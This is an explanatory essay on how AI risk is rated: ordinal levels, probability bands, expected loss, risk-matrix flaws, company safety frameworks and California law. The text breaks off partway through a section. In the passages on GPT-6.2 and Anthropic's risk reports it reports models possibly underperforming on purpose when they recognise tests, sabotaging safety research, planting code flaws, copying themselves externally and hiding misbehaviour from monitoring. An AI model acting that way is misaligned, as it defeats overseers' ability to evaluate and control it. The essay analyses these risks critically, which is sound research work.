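# Rating AI risk by severity, likelihood and timeline: ordinal scales, probability ranges and their problems

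## What a risk rating states

A risk rating is a short judgment of how bad a possible harm would be, how likely it is, when it might happen and, in some schemes, whether anyone could undo it. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long worked with such judgments, and companies, researchers and governments now make them about artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, according to *Risk levels* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The Act sets stricter rules for applications with higher risk.

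Assessors usually keep their ratings in a risk register, a table with one row for each danger. Here is an invented row:

> Loss of control of an AI system: severity Critical, likelihood Medium, timeline 5–10 years, irreversible.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example rating for an AI system that learns to trick its human reviewers. It rates severity as "Catastrophic", occurrence as "Low but non-zero" and detection as "Extremely Low".

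A reader of the invented row learns little except that somebody is worried. "Critical" could mean fifty deaths or fifty million, or a sum of money. "Medium" could be 2% or 40%, over the next year or over the rest of the century. "5–10 years" could be the time until the harm itself or only until the first AI system able to cause it. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, uses the second kind of date. Companies that sign it commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of risk their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions.

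The row also leaves out safeguards. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) compares crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it on the *Queen Elizabeth*, where the hazard is the same but the risk is very different. Likewise, the meaning of a "Medium" rating depends on whether the rater assumed careful testing and monitoring.

The row also doesn't identify who made the judgment. Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox had a rattlesnake in it, put there by someone else. If asked whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said of course not, while people who knew about the snake would have said it was. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is always relative to what an observer knows, and that "absolute" risk turns out to be someone else's perceived risk.

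### The four ratings

Severity is the size of the harm if it happens. Likelihood is the chance that it happens within a given period, called the horizon. Timeline is the range of dates in which assessors expect the harm, or the technology that would make it possible. Reversibility is whether people can undo the harm, how fast and at what cost.

Only two of these appear separately in the definition that much of risk analysis uses. Kaplan and Garrick define a risk as the whole set of triplets, each made up of a scenario (what can happen), its probability and its damage (the consequences). Time enters through the damage. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997), a later talk, points out that damage can have several components (injuries, dollars, wildlife, reputation), can be uncertain, and can change over time. On this view, reversibility describes whether the damage later shrinks back towards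 zero or stays. So "irreversible" is partly a second statement about severity, and an assessor who already considered permanence when choosing "Critical" has counted it twice.

### Arithmetic on labels

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how far they can be renumbered without losing information. A nominal scale only puts things into classes, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale ranks them, like the hardness scale for minerals, and can be renumbered in any way that keeps the order. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like Celsius temperatures or calendar dates. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or a simple count, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

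The invented row mixes these types of scale. "Irreversible" is a class label, and "Critical" and "Medium" are ordinal ratings. Only the timeline has units, because durations form a ratio scale.

Stevens judged a statistic by whether it holds under every permitted renumbering of the scale. Suppose one register contains three Medium risks and another contains two Lows and a High. If Low, Medium and High are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the first register averages 2 and the second 1.67, so the first looks worse. If they are numbered 1, 2 and 10, which keeps the same order, the second register's average rises to 4 and the ranking reverses, although nobody has changed a judgment. The median stays at Medium for the first register and Low for the second under either numbering.

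Multiplying ordinal ratings isn't meaningful. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, remarks that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", yet the same operation seems reasonable when the words are replaced with a 3 and a 1. Many scoring methods do this, including some that use a risk matrix, the grid that turns a likelihood level and a severity level into one priority level.

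Stevens himself allowed that averaging ordinal data, which his rule forbids, often leads to fruitful results, and that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject the typology as a guide to practice. The error from averaging depends on how unequal the steps between levels are. This is a particular problem for AI risk, because a top severity level may include harms that differ by a factor of a million.

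### Expected loss

With a ratio scale for the harm and a probability for the chance, multiplication is legitimate. Expected loss is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then summed:

E = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

where each p is the probability of a scenario and each d the damage in it. Suppose that an AI system may cause at most one of three losses in the coming year (the figures are invented):

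| Loss | Probability within the year | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $100,000 |
| $50 million | 1% | $500,000 |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $1,000,000 |

The expected loss is $1.6 million, and more than half of it comes from an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If that probability is ten times too low, the true expected loss is $10.6 million. If it is ten times too high, the true expected loss is $0.7 million.

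A company that loses exactly $1.6 million every year has the same expected loss as the one in the example, but hardly anyone would call their positions alike. As TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* explains, the single figure doesn't show the separate probabilities and damages, or how much each scenario contributes. Kaplan and Garrick thought the phrase "probability times consequence" was misleading for this reason. They preferred a curve that gives, for each size of loss, the probability of losing at least that much. In the example, that probability is 11.01% for $1 million, 1.01% for $50 million and 0.01% for $10 billion. They also proposed an extra row, "other", for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, with its own probability. For AI, that probability would be hard to estimate and probably shouldn't be small.

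### What the probability of a single event means

People will lose control of AI once or not at all, so it is not obvious what a "10%" chance of it could mean.

On the frequency view, a probability is the proportion of cases that turned out a certain way. This works for repeated events such as phishing attacks but fails for single events. If a coin is tossed only once, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who accepted this consequence and held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning.

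An analyst can try to estimate a frequency by counting similar events, but must first choose which events are similar. A man's chance of reaching 80 differs depending on whether we group him with males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. This problem is severe for AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a study that compared people worried about AI catastrophe with sceptics. The worried group found the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction persuasive, while the sceptics thought of how slowly sweeping changes tend to happen. The two groups seem to have chosen different comparison classes, and counting cases will not settle which is right.

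The main alternative treats probability as a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick explain this with a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They define "probability 0.632" as the confidence a reasonable person has that a blindfolded draw will produce number 632 or lower. A person who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow claims the same confidence that the horse will win. Frequency serves as a reference for the scale, as the standard metre does for length, and the scale can then be applied to events that nobody can repeat.

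Bets offer a way to measure degrees of belief. If 7 cents is the price at which a person would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays a dollar if an event happens, that person's probability for the event is 7%. The prices a person gives for different bets also have to be consistent. Suppose someone prices such a bet at 5 cents for a catastrophe before 2035, 10 cents for a first catastrophe between 2035 and 2050, and 12 cents for a catastrophe at any time before 2050. A trader can sell this person the first two bets for 15 cents, buy the third from them for 12, and keep 3 cents whatever happens, because the payoffs cancel. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The classic argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability is that anyone whose beliefs break those rules can be made to lose money in this way.

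Someone who wins a bet on human extinction cannot collect. The usual solution is to ask people what price they would consider fair for such a bet, whether or not anyone trades.

Probabilities can be coherent but foolish, because the rules of probability allow a person to give AI catastrophe either 0.0001% or 99%. Kaplan, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, held that two people with exactly the same total knowledge must assign the same probability. Others in the degree-of-belief tradition, such as Bruno de Finetti, required only coherence and consistent updating. Depending on the view, an expert's 10% is either an estimate of the probability that the evidence supports, which an expert could get wrong, or a report of the expert's own degree of belief.

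Calibration is one way to check such reports. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and events given 70% about seven times in ten. This is a property of a long series of forecasts, so a single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration also doesn't measure how close each forecast is to the truth. A forecaster who answers "50%" to a hundred questions, of which fifty turn out yes, is perfectly calibrated. Another who says 80% for those fifty and 20% for the rest is badly calibrated, but closer to the truth on every question. Partly for such reasons, some philosophers think calibration is a poor measure of beliefs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*).

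### Chance, ignorance and ranges

Someone might give a probability of 50% because they know a coin is fair, or because they know nothing about the outcome. Risk analysts call the uncertainty in the first case aleatoric (chance variation) and in the second epistemic (lack of knowledge). In Lohn's example of a die, aleatoric uncertainty is not knowing which face will come up, and epistemic uncertainty is not knowing what is written on the faces.

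The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is not always clear. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not, so the label depends on the modeller. The two kinds can also occur together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, observe that the wind on a building varies by chance, but engineers know its pattern only from limited records. Kaplan's "probability of frequency" format handles such cases by having the analyst assume that a true frequency exists and draw a probability curve over its possible values. An analyst could do the same for how often a safeguard fails across many deployments of an AI system.

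Most of the uncertainty about AI risk is epistemic. Touzet and colleagues attribute it to sparse historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and the way developers train systems whose inner workings they cannot read. Probability estimates may therefore change a lot with new evidence. More tosses of a fair coin don't change the 50% probability of heads, but one good experiment could move a 50% estimate based on ignorance to 5% or 95%. Researchers disagree about whether to express this kind of uncertainty as a probability. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Lohn thinks probability suits uncertainty about how a die will land but is a poor fit for uncertainty about what is on its unseen faces.

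A range such as "1% to 20%" can mean different things. It may show one person's uncertainty, if that person would buy the dollar bet at 1 cent, sell it at 20 cents, and do neither in between. It may show the spread among people. In the study that Lohn describes, the sceptical group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%. That 250-fold gap could exist even if everyone in both groups felt sure. Or the range may come from varying a model's assumptions. In a Monte Carlo simulation, for instance, analysts replace each single estimate with a distribution and run thousands of trials with values drawn from it. The width of the range then reflects only the doubts that the modellers put in, so if they left out a step on the way to the harm, the range will not widen to cover it.

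### Five views of how to express AI risk

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what belongs in the register. Some would keep named levels such as Critical and Medium, which they consider about as precise as the evidence allows. Some want probabilities from elicitation, a structured procedure in which experts or practised forecasters give estimates. Risk modellers prefer to estimate each step in a chain separately and calculate the probability from those estimates. Some reject all such numbers and think policy should not use probabilities of AI catastrophe. Others would report a range that shows how much is unknown, for example with Belief and Plausibility, two measures from evidence theory that separate the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it.

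## The case for named levels and coarse bands

A team can sort forty dangers into four levels in an afternoon without a database of past incidents, which does not exist for most AI dangers. A figure like "3.7%" suggests a precision that the evidence may not support, while "Low" makes it clear that the estimate is rough. Levels are also easy to communicate, because a board member who has never studied probability can see which square of a risk matrix is red.

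Talbot (2017), who has helped build a commercial risk-assessment tool, argues from experience in *What's right with risk matrices?* that matrices are most useful in workshops, where the discussion sometimes matters more than the resulting rating. The team leaves with a rough order of priority. Somebody has to deal with any danger in the top ten, so it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth.

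The essay replies to a 2008 critique by Tony Cox, who argued among other things that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Talbot accepts Cox's points and adds that matrices leave out time frames, but thinks most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix alone. Managers can use a matrix to decide what to look at first, but they should decide what to spend by comparing the cost of each remedy with its benefit, remembering that one remedy often reduces several risks.

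Some of Talbot's replies are weaker. Talbot is right that any assessment tool can give two different risks the same rating, but a tool that produces percentages will do so much less often than one with five levels. Talbot also adds the likelihood and consequence scores and expects multiplication to give the same priorities, which it doesn't always do. A risk that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence ranks above one that scores 2 and 3 under addition (6 against 5), but below it under multiplication (5 against 6).

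The defence also depends on the team defining its terms. Talbot wants every entry in a register to state the asset at risk, the source of the danger, the event and the consequence. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean a foreign intelligence operation or a briefcase stolen from a car, and no team can rate both at once. By this standard, "loss of control of an AI system" is too vague to rate, because it states an event but not which system is involved, the cause or the consequence.

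Talbot gives the example of a pipe that leaks onto a kitchen floor, where someone may slip. The assessors first call a minor injury "Unlikely", which they have defined as a chance below 35%. Then they check the incident reports, find more than seven such injuries in ten years, and move the rating up a level. They also raise the consequence from "Insignificant" to "Negligible" because an internal committee would look into an injury. The assessors use the definitions and the records together to correct a careless first guess. Talbot adds that a plumber costs so little that the company should fix the pipe whatever the rating. Assessors of an AI catastrophe can write equally careful definitions, but they have no incident reports to check their first guesses against.

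### Levels that trigger safeguards

A level can also be tied to an action. If a company decides in advance that it will not release a "Critical" model without certain protections, the rating determines what happens next. A probability of 4% can do this only once somebody has chosen a cut-off. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to arms control, where the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable whatever their exact probability. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that set such thresholds for their own models.

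The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must have them during development as well. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. One criterion for choosing these categories is that the harm would be immediate or irremediable.

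OpenAI's latest ratings show how much its use of "Critical" differs from the one in the invented register row. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes the system card, OpenAI's published account of how it tested the two models. Both reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and Astra also reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI released them anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

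That decision is easier to understand if "Critical" is read as a capability threshold rather than an estimate of risk. The label describes what a model could do, and reaching it triggers safeguards. A risk estimate also has to cover who might misuse the model, how well the safeguards work and how much harm would follow. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the threshold measures the hazard, while the risk also depends on the safeguards.

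Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. Evaluators run tests that should give warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

Capability thresholds need less data than risk estimates because evaluators can test a model now, without data on catastrophes that haven't happened. But the tests have to be trustworthy. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating for biology but isn't confident of this, partly because a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose. According to the system card, Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

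Anthropic has loosened the link between level and action. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in early 2026, centres on a roadmap of planned safety work and risk reports published every three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change the contents at any time. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the new version drops Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot adequately assure safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

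Both men have a point. A company that fixed its thresholds in 2023 would have had little idea what models would be like in 2026. But the argument that levels lead to action is weak if the company has only a weak obligation to act. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. A reader comparing "below the threshold" in two successive reports must first check that the threshold has not changed.

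A model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises.

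The risk can also rise while the capability rating stays the same. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons. For the next eleven months the filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The models were no more capable than Anthropic had thought. But after discovering the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

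### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

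The law defines how large a harm must be before it counts, but it describes likelihood only in words. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and lawmakers attached no percentage to either term, so developers don't know how probable a harm has to be.

Lawmakers and companies have chosen different thresholds for severity. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI's financial threshold for "severe harm" is at least a hundred times that of California's SB 53. An AI-enabled cyberattack that caused $5 billion in property damage and no deaths would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall well short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

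Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define risk tiers for each of their models that is among the most advanced, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The tiers must be based on what the model can do, though companies may add other measures, such as how it tends to behave. Companies must also estimate how probable and how severe each harm is. They can choose the format, such as a word like "moderate", a matrix, or a percentage range for probability with a euro range for damage.

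That flexibility makes assessments hard to compare. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define them, and researchers have not agreed on what they are. Two companies could both comply if one rated a danger in words and the other rated the same kind of danger in percentages, but a regulator would struggle to tell which danger was greater.

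### Bands with numbers attached

A rating scale can keep its levels and still give each one a numerical meaning. The UK government does this in its National Risk Register, a public list of the emergencies that the country might face. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, describe its likelihood bands, which apply to a reasonable worst-case version of each emergency:

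| Band | Likelihood | Cases in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | fewer than 1 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 5 to 25 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 25 to 125 |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 125 |

Each boundary is five times the one below it. Equal steps of 20 percentage points would put almost every emergency in the lowest band. The labels 1 to 5 don't show this pattern, so Sutherland and colleagues tested the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead, and found that they helped readers when the scale is not linear.

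Experts who cannot choose between 2% and 4% can still agree on band 3 (1% to 5%), and a reader who disagrees can say by how much. The bands also let an assessor estimate expected loss. If a danger falls in band 3 and would cause between $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, the expected loss is between $10 million (1% of $1 billion) and $500 million (5% of $10 billion). That range is wide, but an assessor with only "Medium" and "High" could not calculate one.

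Bands don't remove disagreement, though. Estimates of 4.9% and 5.1% are practically identical but fall on either side of a 5% boundary. The lowest band is a bigger problem for AI because it has no floor, so a one in a thousand chance of human extinction and a one in a billion chance would both be rated 1. The difference may not matter to a risk manager planning for floods, but for extinction it could determine whether the danger deserves any attention.

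Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear industry, to AI. Each step up their scale multiplies the quantity by about ten, so the scale can reach much smaller probabilities and much larger harms without dozens of levels. In the procedure Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors begin with a structured list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, its affordances (what it has the means to do) and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they consider how competence or incompetence could cause harm. They trace paths forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to the conditions that would have made it possible. Then they assign bands using standard descriptions, record their assumptions and doubts, and gather the results in a report card.

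This meets Talbot's demand for definitions much better than a bare "Critical", and critics can challenge the written assumptions. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", although Wisakanto is one of the paper's co-authors. The width of the bands limits their use for comparing estimates. Two assessors whose estimates differ by a factor of three will choose the same tenfold band only about half the time, assuming their estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere within a band on a logarithmic scale. A system could also move from the bottom of a band to the top, becoming almost ten times as dangerous, without its rating changing.

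### Anthropic's "low" and METR's "low"

Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment, the danger that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend, without giving numbers. The first of these ratings appeared in October 2025 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "very low" meant the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to later catastrophes. Anthropic had explained one vague word with another, so a reader still couldn't tell whether it meant one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

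In February 2026 Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". By April the rating was still "very low", but Anthropic added that the risk was higher than before, a change too small for the scale to show. In August the rating rose to "low", although the company acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

The August rating covers two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The danger is that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument. Anthropic considers eight pathways, among them holding back effort on safety research, planting flaws in code to help future models, and copying itself to outside computers. It then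 divides misalignment into three kinds and breaks down the expected harm from each. In words, the post's breakdown looks roughly like this:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Chance that mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, in most situations | very low | not rated | somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | low, together with harm | low, together with chance | low |

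This is far more informative than a single word. A critic can see, for instance, that if a model were consistently misaligned, Anthropic would be only moderately confident of preventing the harm. Its low rating for that kind of risk depends mostly on the belief that no such model exists.

Describing probabilities in words makes it hard to check whether an argument's steps support its conclusion. For some of the harms, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would likely make several attempts, many would likely fall where the company is monitoring, staff would then likely detect at least one, and they would likely stop the harm. Each step assumes the one before, so the probabilities multiply. If "likely" means 80%, all four steps succeed only 41% of the time. If it means 95%, they succeed 81% of the time. The chance of preventing harm would be somewhat higher, because staff might also catch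 a model that tried only once. Both 80% and 95% are ordinary meanings of "likely", but only 95% supports the conclusion that mitigation is likely.

Several of the ratings also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour from Anthropic's checks. That claim makes the absence of evidence for serious misalignment reassuring, so if it is wrong, several "low" ratings lose their support at once. Anthropic acknowledges that models might be better at concealment, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

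Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

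Anthropic and METR chose the same word for the risk, but METR's reasons for choosing it are much less reassuring. If the risk is low because safeguards are strong, the rating may still hold when a more capable model arrives. But if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating could stop being accurate with the next release, even if the safeguards keep working. In the first case, a company can concentrate on maintaining the safeguards it has, while in the second it needs better ones before its models improve.

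Even if Anthropic and METR had both written "1%" instead of "low", they could have disagreed just as much about why. Percentages would, however, have shown whether they agreed about the size of the risk, which the shared rating leaves open.

A rating of "low" also doesn't show how confident the raters are. The same August report rated the risk from automated research "low", but ai.rud.is reads Anthropic as giving that rating with noticeably less conviction than before, because its models now score near the maximum on its best task-based tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that risk.

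Levels can show some of this missing information if assessors chart them differently. One of Talbot's sample charts plots each risk first without controls and then with the current ones, and uses the size of the symbol to show confidence. On such a chart, METR's view of the July models would appear as small symbols, low on the chart and close together. A company with dangerous models and excellent safeguards would have a large symbol high on the chart without controls, and another far below it with them, in the same square as METR's.

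## The case against ordinal scales

Somebody who has rated forty dangers still has to decide which to deal with first, and a risk matrix turns the ratings into an order. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, describes how oil and gas companies do this. It summarises a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who list five steps:

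1. Choose the size of the grid, most often five rows by five columns, and its colours.
2. List the events that might go wrong and the losses each could cause.
3. Estimate the probability and the size of each loss.
4. Put each loss in its cell.
5. Rank the losses by score or colour.

Red means the company must act, yellow means it should watch the risk and reduce it if it can, and green means it can accept the risk.

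Suppose an AI coding agent has a 15% chance of deleting a customer's database this year, which would cost $8 million. On the study's example scales, a chance of 10% to 20% is "seldom" and scores 4, and a loss of $5 million to $20 million is "severe" and scores 5. A company that multiplies the scores enters 20 in its register, and nobody can recover the 15% or the $8 million from that number.

### Range compression

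In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined how this loss of information affects the ranking. One effect is range compression, where very different risks get the same label. On the oil industry scale above, every loss over $20 million is "catastrophic" and gets the top score of 6. BP lost about $50 billion from the Macondo oil spill, which is 2,500 times that threshold.

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The smallest possible grid shows why the share is so low. Let probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, split both at 0.5, and measure risk as their product. Hazards below 0.5 on both scales are Low, hazards above it on both are High, and the rest are Medium. If hazards are equally likely to fall anywhere on the grid, pairs divide up as follows:

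| Pair | Share of all pairs | Is the order certain to be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 37.5% | No, the labels give no order |
| Medium with Low, or Medium with High | 50% | No |
| Low with High | 12.5% | Yes |

A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A Medium hazard with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.1 has a product of 0.09, while a Low hazard with 0.4 on both scales has a product of 0.16. Only the comparison of Low with High is reliable, because no Low product exceeds 0.25 and no High product falls below it. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order depends on the grid, its colours and the mix of hazards.

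This result is less damning than it sounds, because on the same assumptions a Medium hazard is larger than a Low one about 83% of the time. However, the user can't tell from the matrix which comparisons belong to the other 17%.

### What consistency requires

Cox then asked how a designer must colour a matrix for it to agree at least roughly with the underlying numbers. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the three conditions Cox imposed.

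Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. Betweenness requires that a risk whose probability and severity both rise must pass through another colour between green and red. Consistent colouring requires risks of equal size to share a colour. No grid can fully satisfy this last condition, because risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve while the borders between cells are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore applied it only to red and green and exempted the colours in between.

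These mild-looking conditions leave the designer almost no freedom. A red cell cannot share an edge with a green one, because the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would leave some larger risks on the green side and some smaller ones on the red side. Red also cannot appear in the bottom row or the left-hand column, because every cell there contains risks close to zero. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours, and a three-by-three matrix with equal steps and three colours can have only this pattern:

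| Probability | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | green | yellow | red |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | green | yellow | yellow |
| 0 to ⅓ | green | green | green |

A four-by-four matrix also has a single solution, with green along the left and bottom edges, four red cells in the top right corner and yellow everywhere else.

Neither pattern suits AI risk. In the three-by-three matrix, a 30% chance of the worst harm on the scale is green. And the matrix still places some smaller risks above larger ones, because the product of likelihood and severity can reach 0.33 in the bottom right green cell but starts at 0.11 in the central yellow cell.

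As Krisper notes, this colouring is for scales with equal steps. Designers have more freedom to choose colours when a scale's bands grow by a constant factor, like the likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register, but only if the lowest band has a minimum above zero. If "below 0.2%" extends down to zero, a red cell in that row will contain some risks smaller than those in green cells, however severe the harm. So designers who want to colour an unlikely human extinction red and keep the matrix consistent must first set a minimum probability for that row.

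Cox's conditions concern grids that combine two ratings. They don't apply to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, which measure only capability.

### How a matrix can reverse the order

The 83% figure above assumes that probability and severity are unrelated. If severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, a matrix can be "worse than useless", in Cox's words, ranking hazards less accurately than a coin toss would.

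Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. With a constant of 0.75, the two-by-two grid rates hazards like this:

| Severity | Probability | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
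| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

When a hazard on the line has a severity between 0.25 and 0.5, its probability is also in that range. The matrix rates these hazards Low, though their probability times severity is between 0.125 and 0.141. It rates every other hazard on the line Medium, though their products are all below 0.125. The matrix therefore orders every pair of a Low and a Medium hazard wrongly, which is worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

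The reversal happens because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The largest risks are therefore in the middle of the table, where neither value reaches 0.5. The hazards at either end are rated Medium because one value exceeds 0.5, however small the other is.

It may be reasonable to worry more about a rare disaster than about a moderate harm with a somewhat larger expected loss, and this might justify a higher rating for the severe hazards at the bottom of the table. But the hazards at the top are milder than the ones rated Low and also have smaller expected losses, so the same reasoning cannot justify rating them higher.

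Vatanpour and colleagues expect severity and frequency to be negatively correlated in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, because people have already worked to make the most serious harms rare. AI risk probably has the same pattern. Chatbots make mistakes every day, usually with little harm, while an AI catastrophe would be rare.

To test how much this matters in practice, they rated twelve infections transmissible by blood transfusion, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix showed severe range compression, with calculated risks in the low category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But it did not reverse the order of the risks, and its logarithmic scales probably helped with that. Epstein-Barr virus, in the medium category, had a calculated risk of 90, well above every infection in the low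 category. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that users should keep the matrix but understand its flaw, and use it to inform decisions rather than determine them.

### Multiplying and adding levels

Aviation regulators use multiplied scores too. According to Wolters Kluwer, an example matrix from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority implies that a "remote" chance of a "hazardous" outcome is twice as risky as an "improbable" chance of a "major" one.

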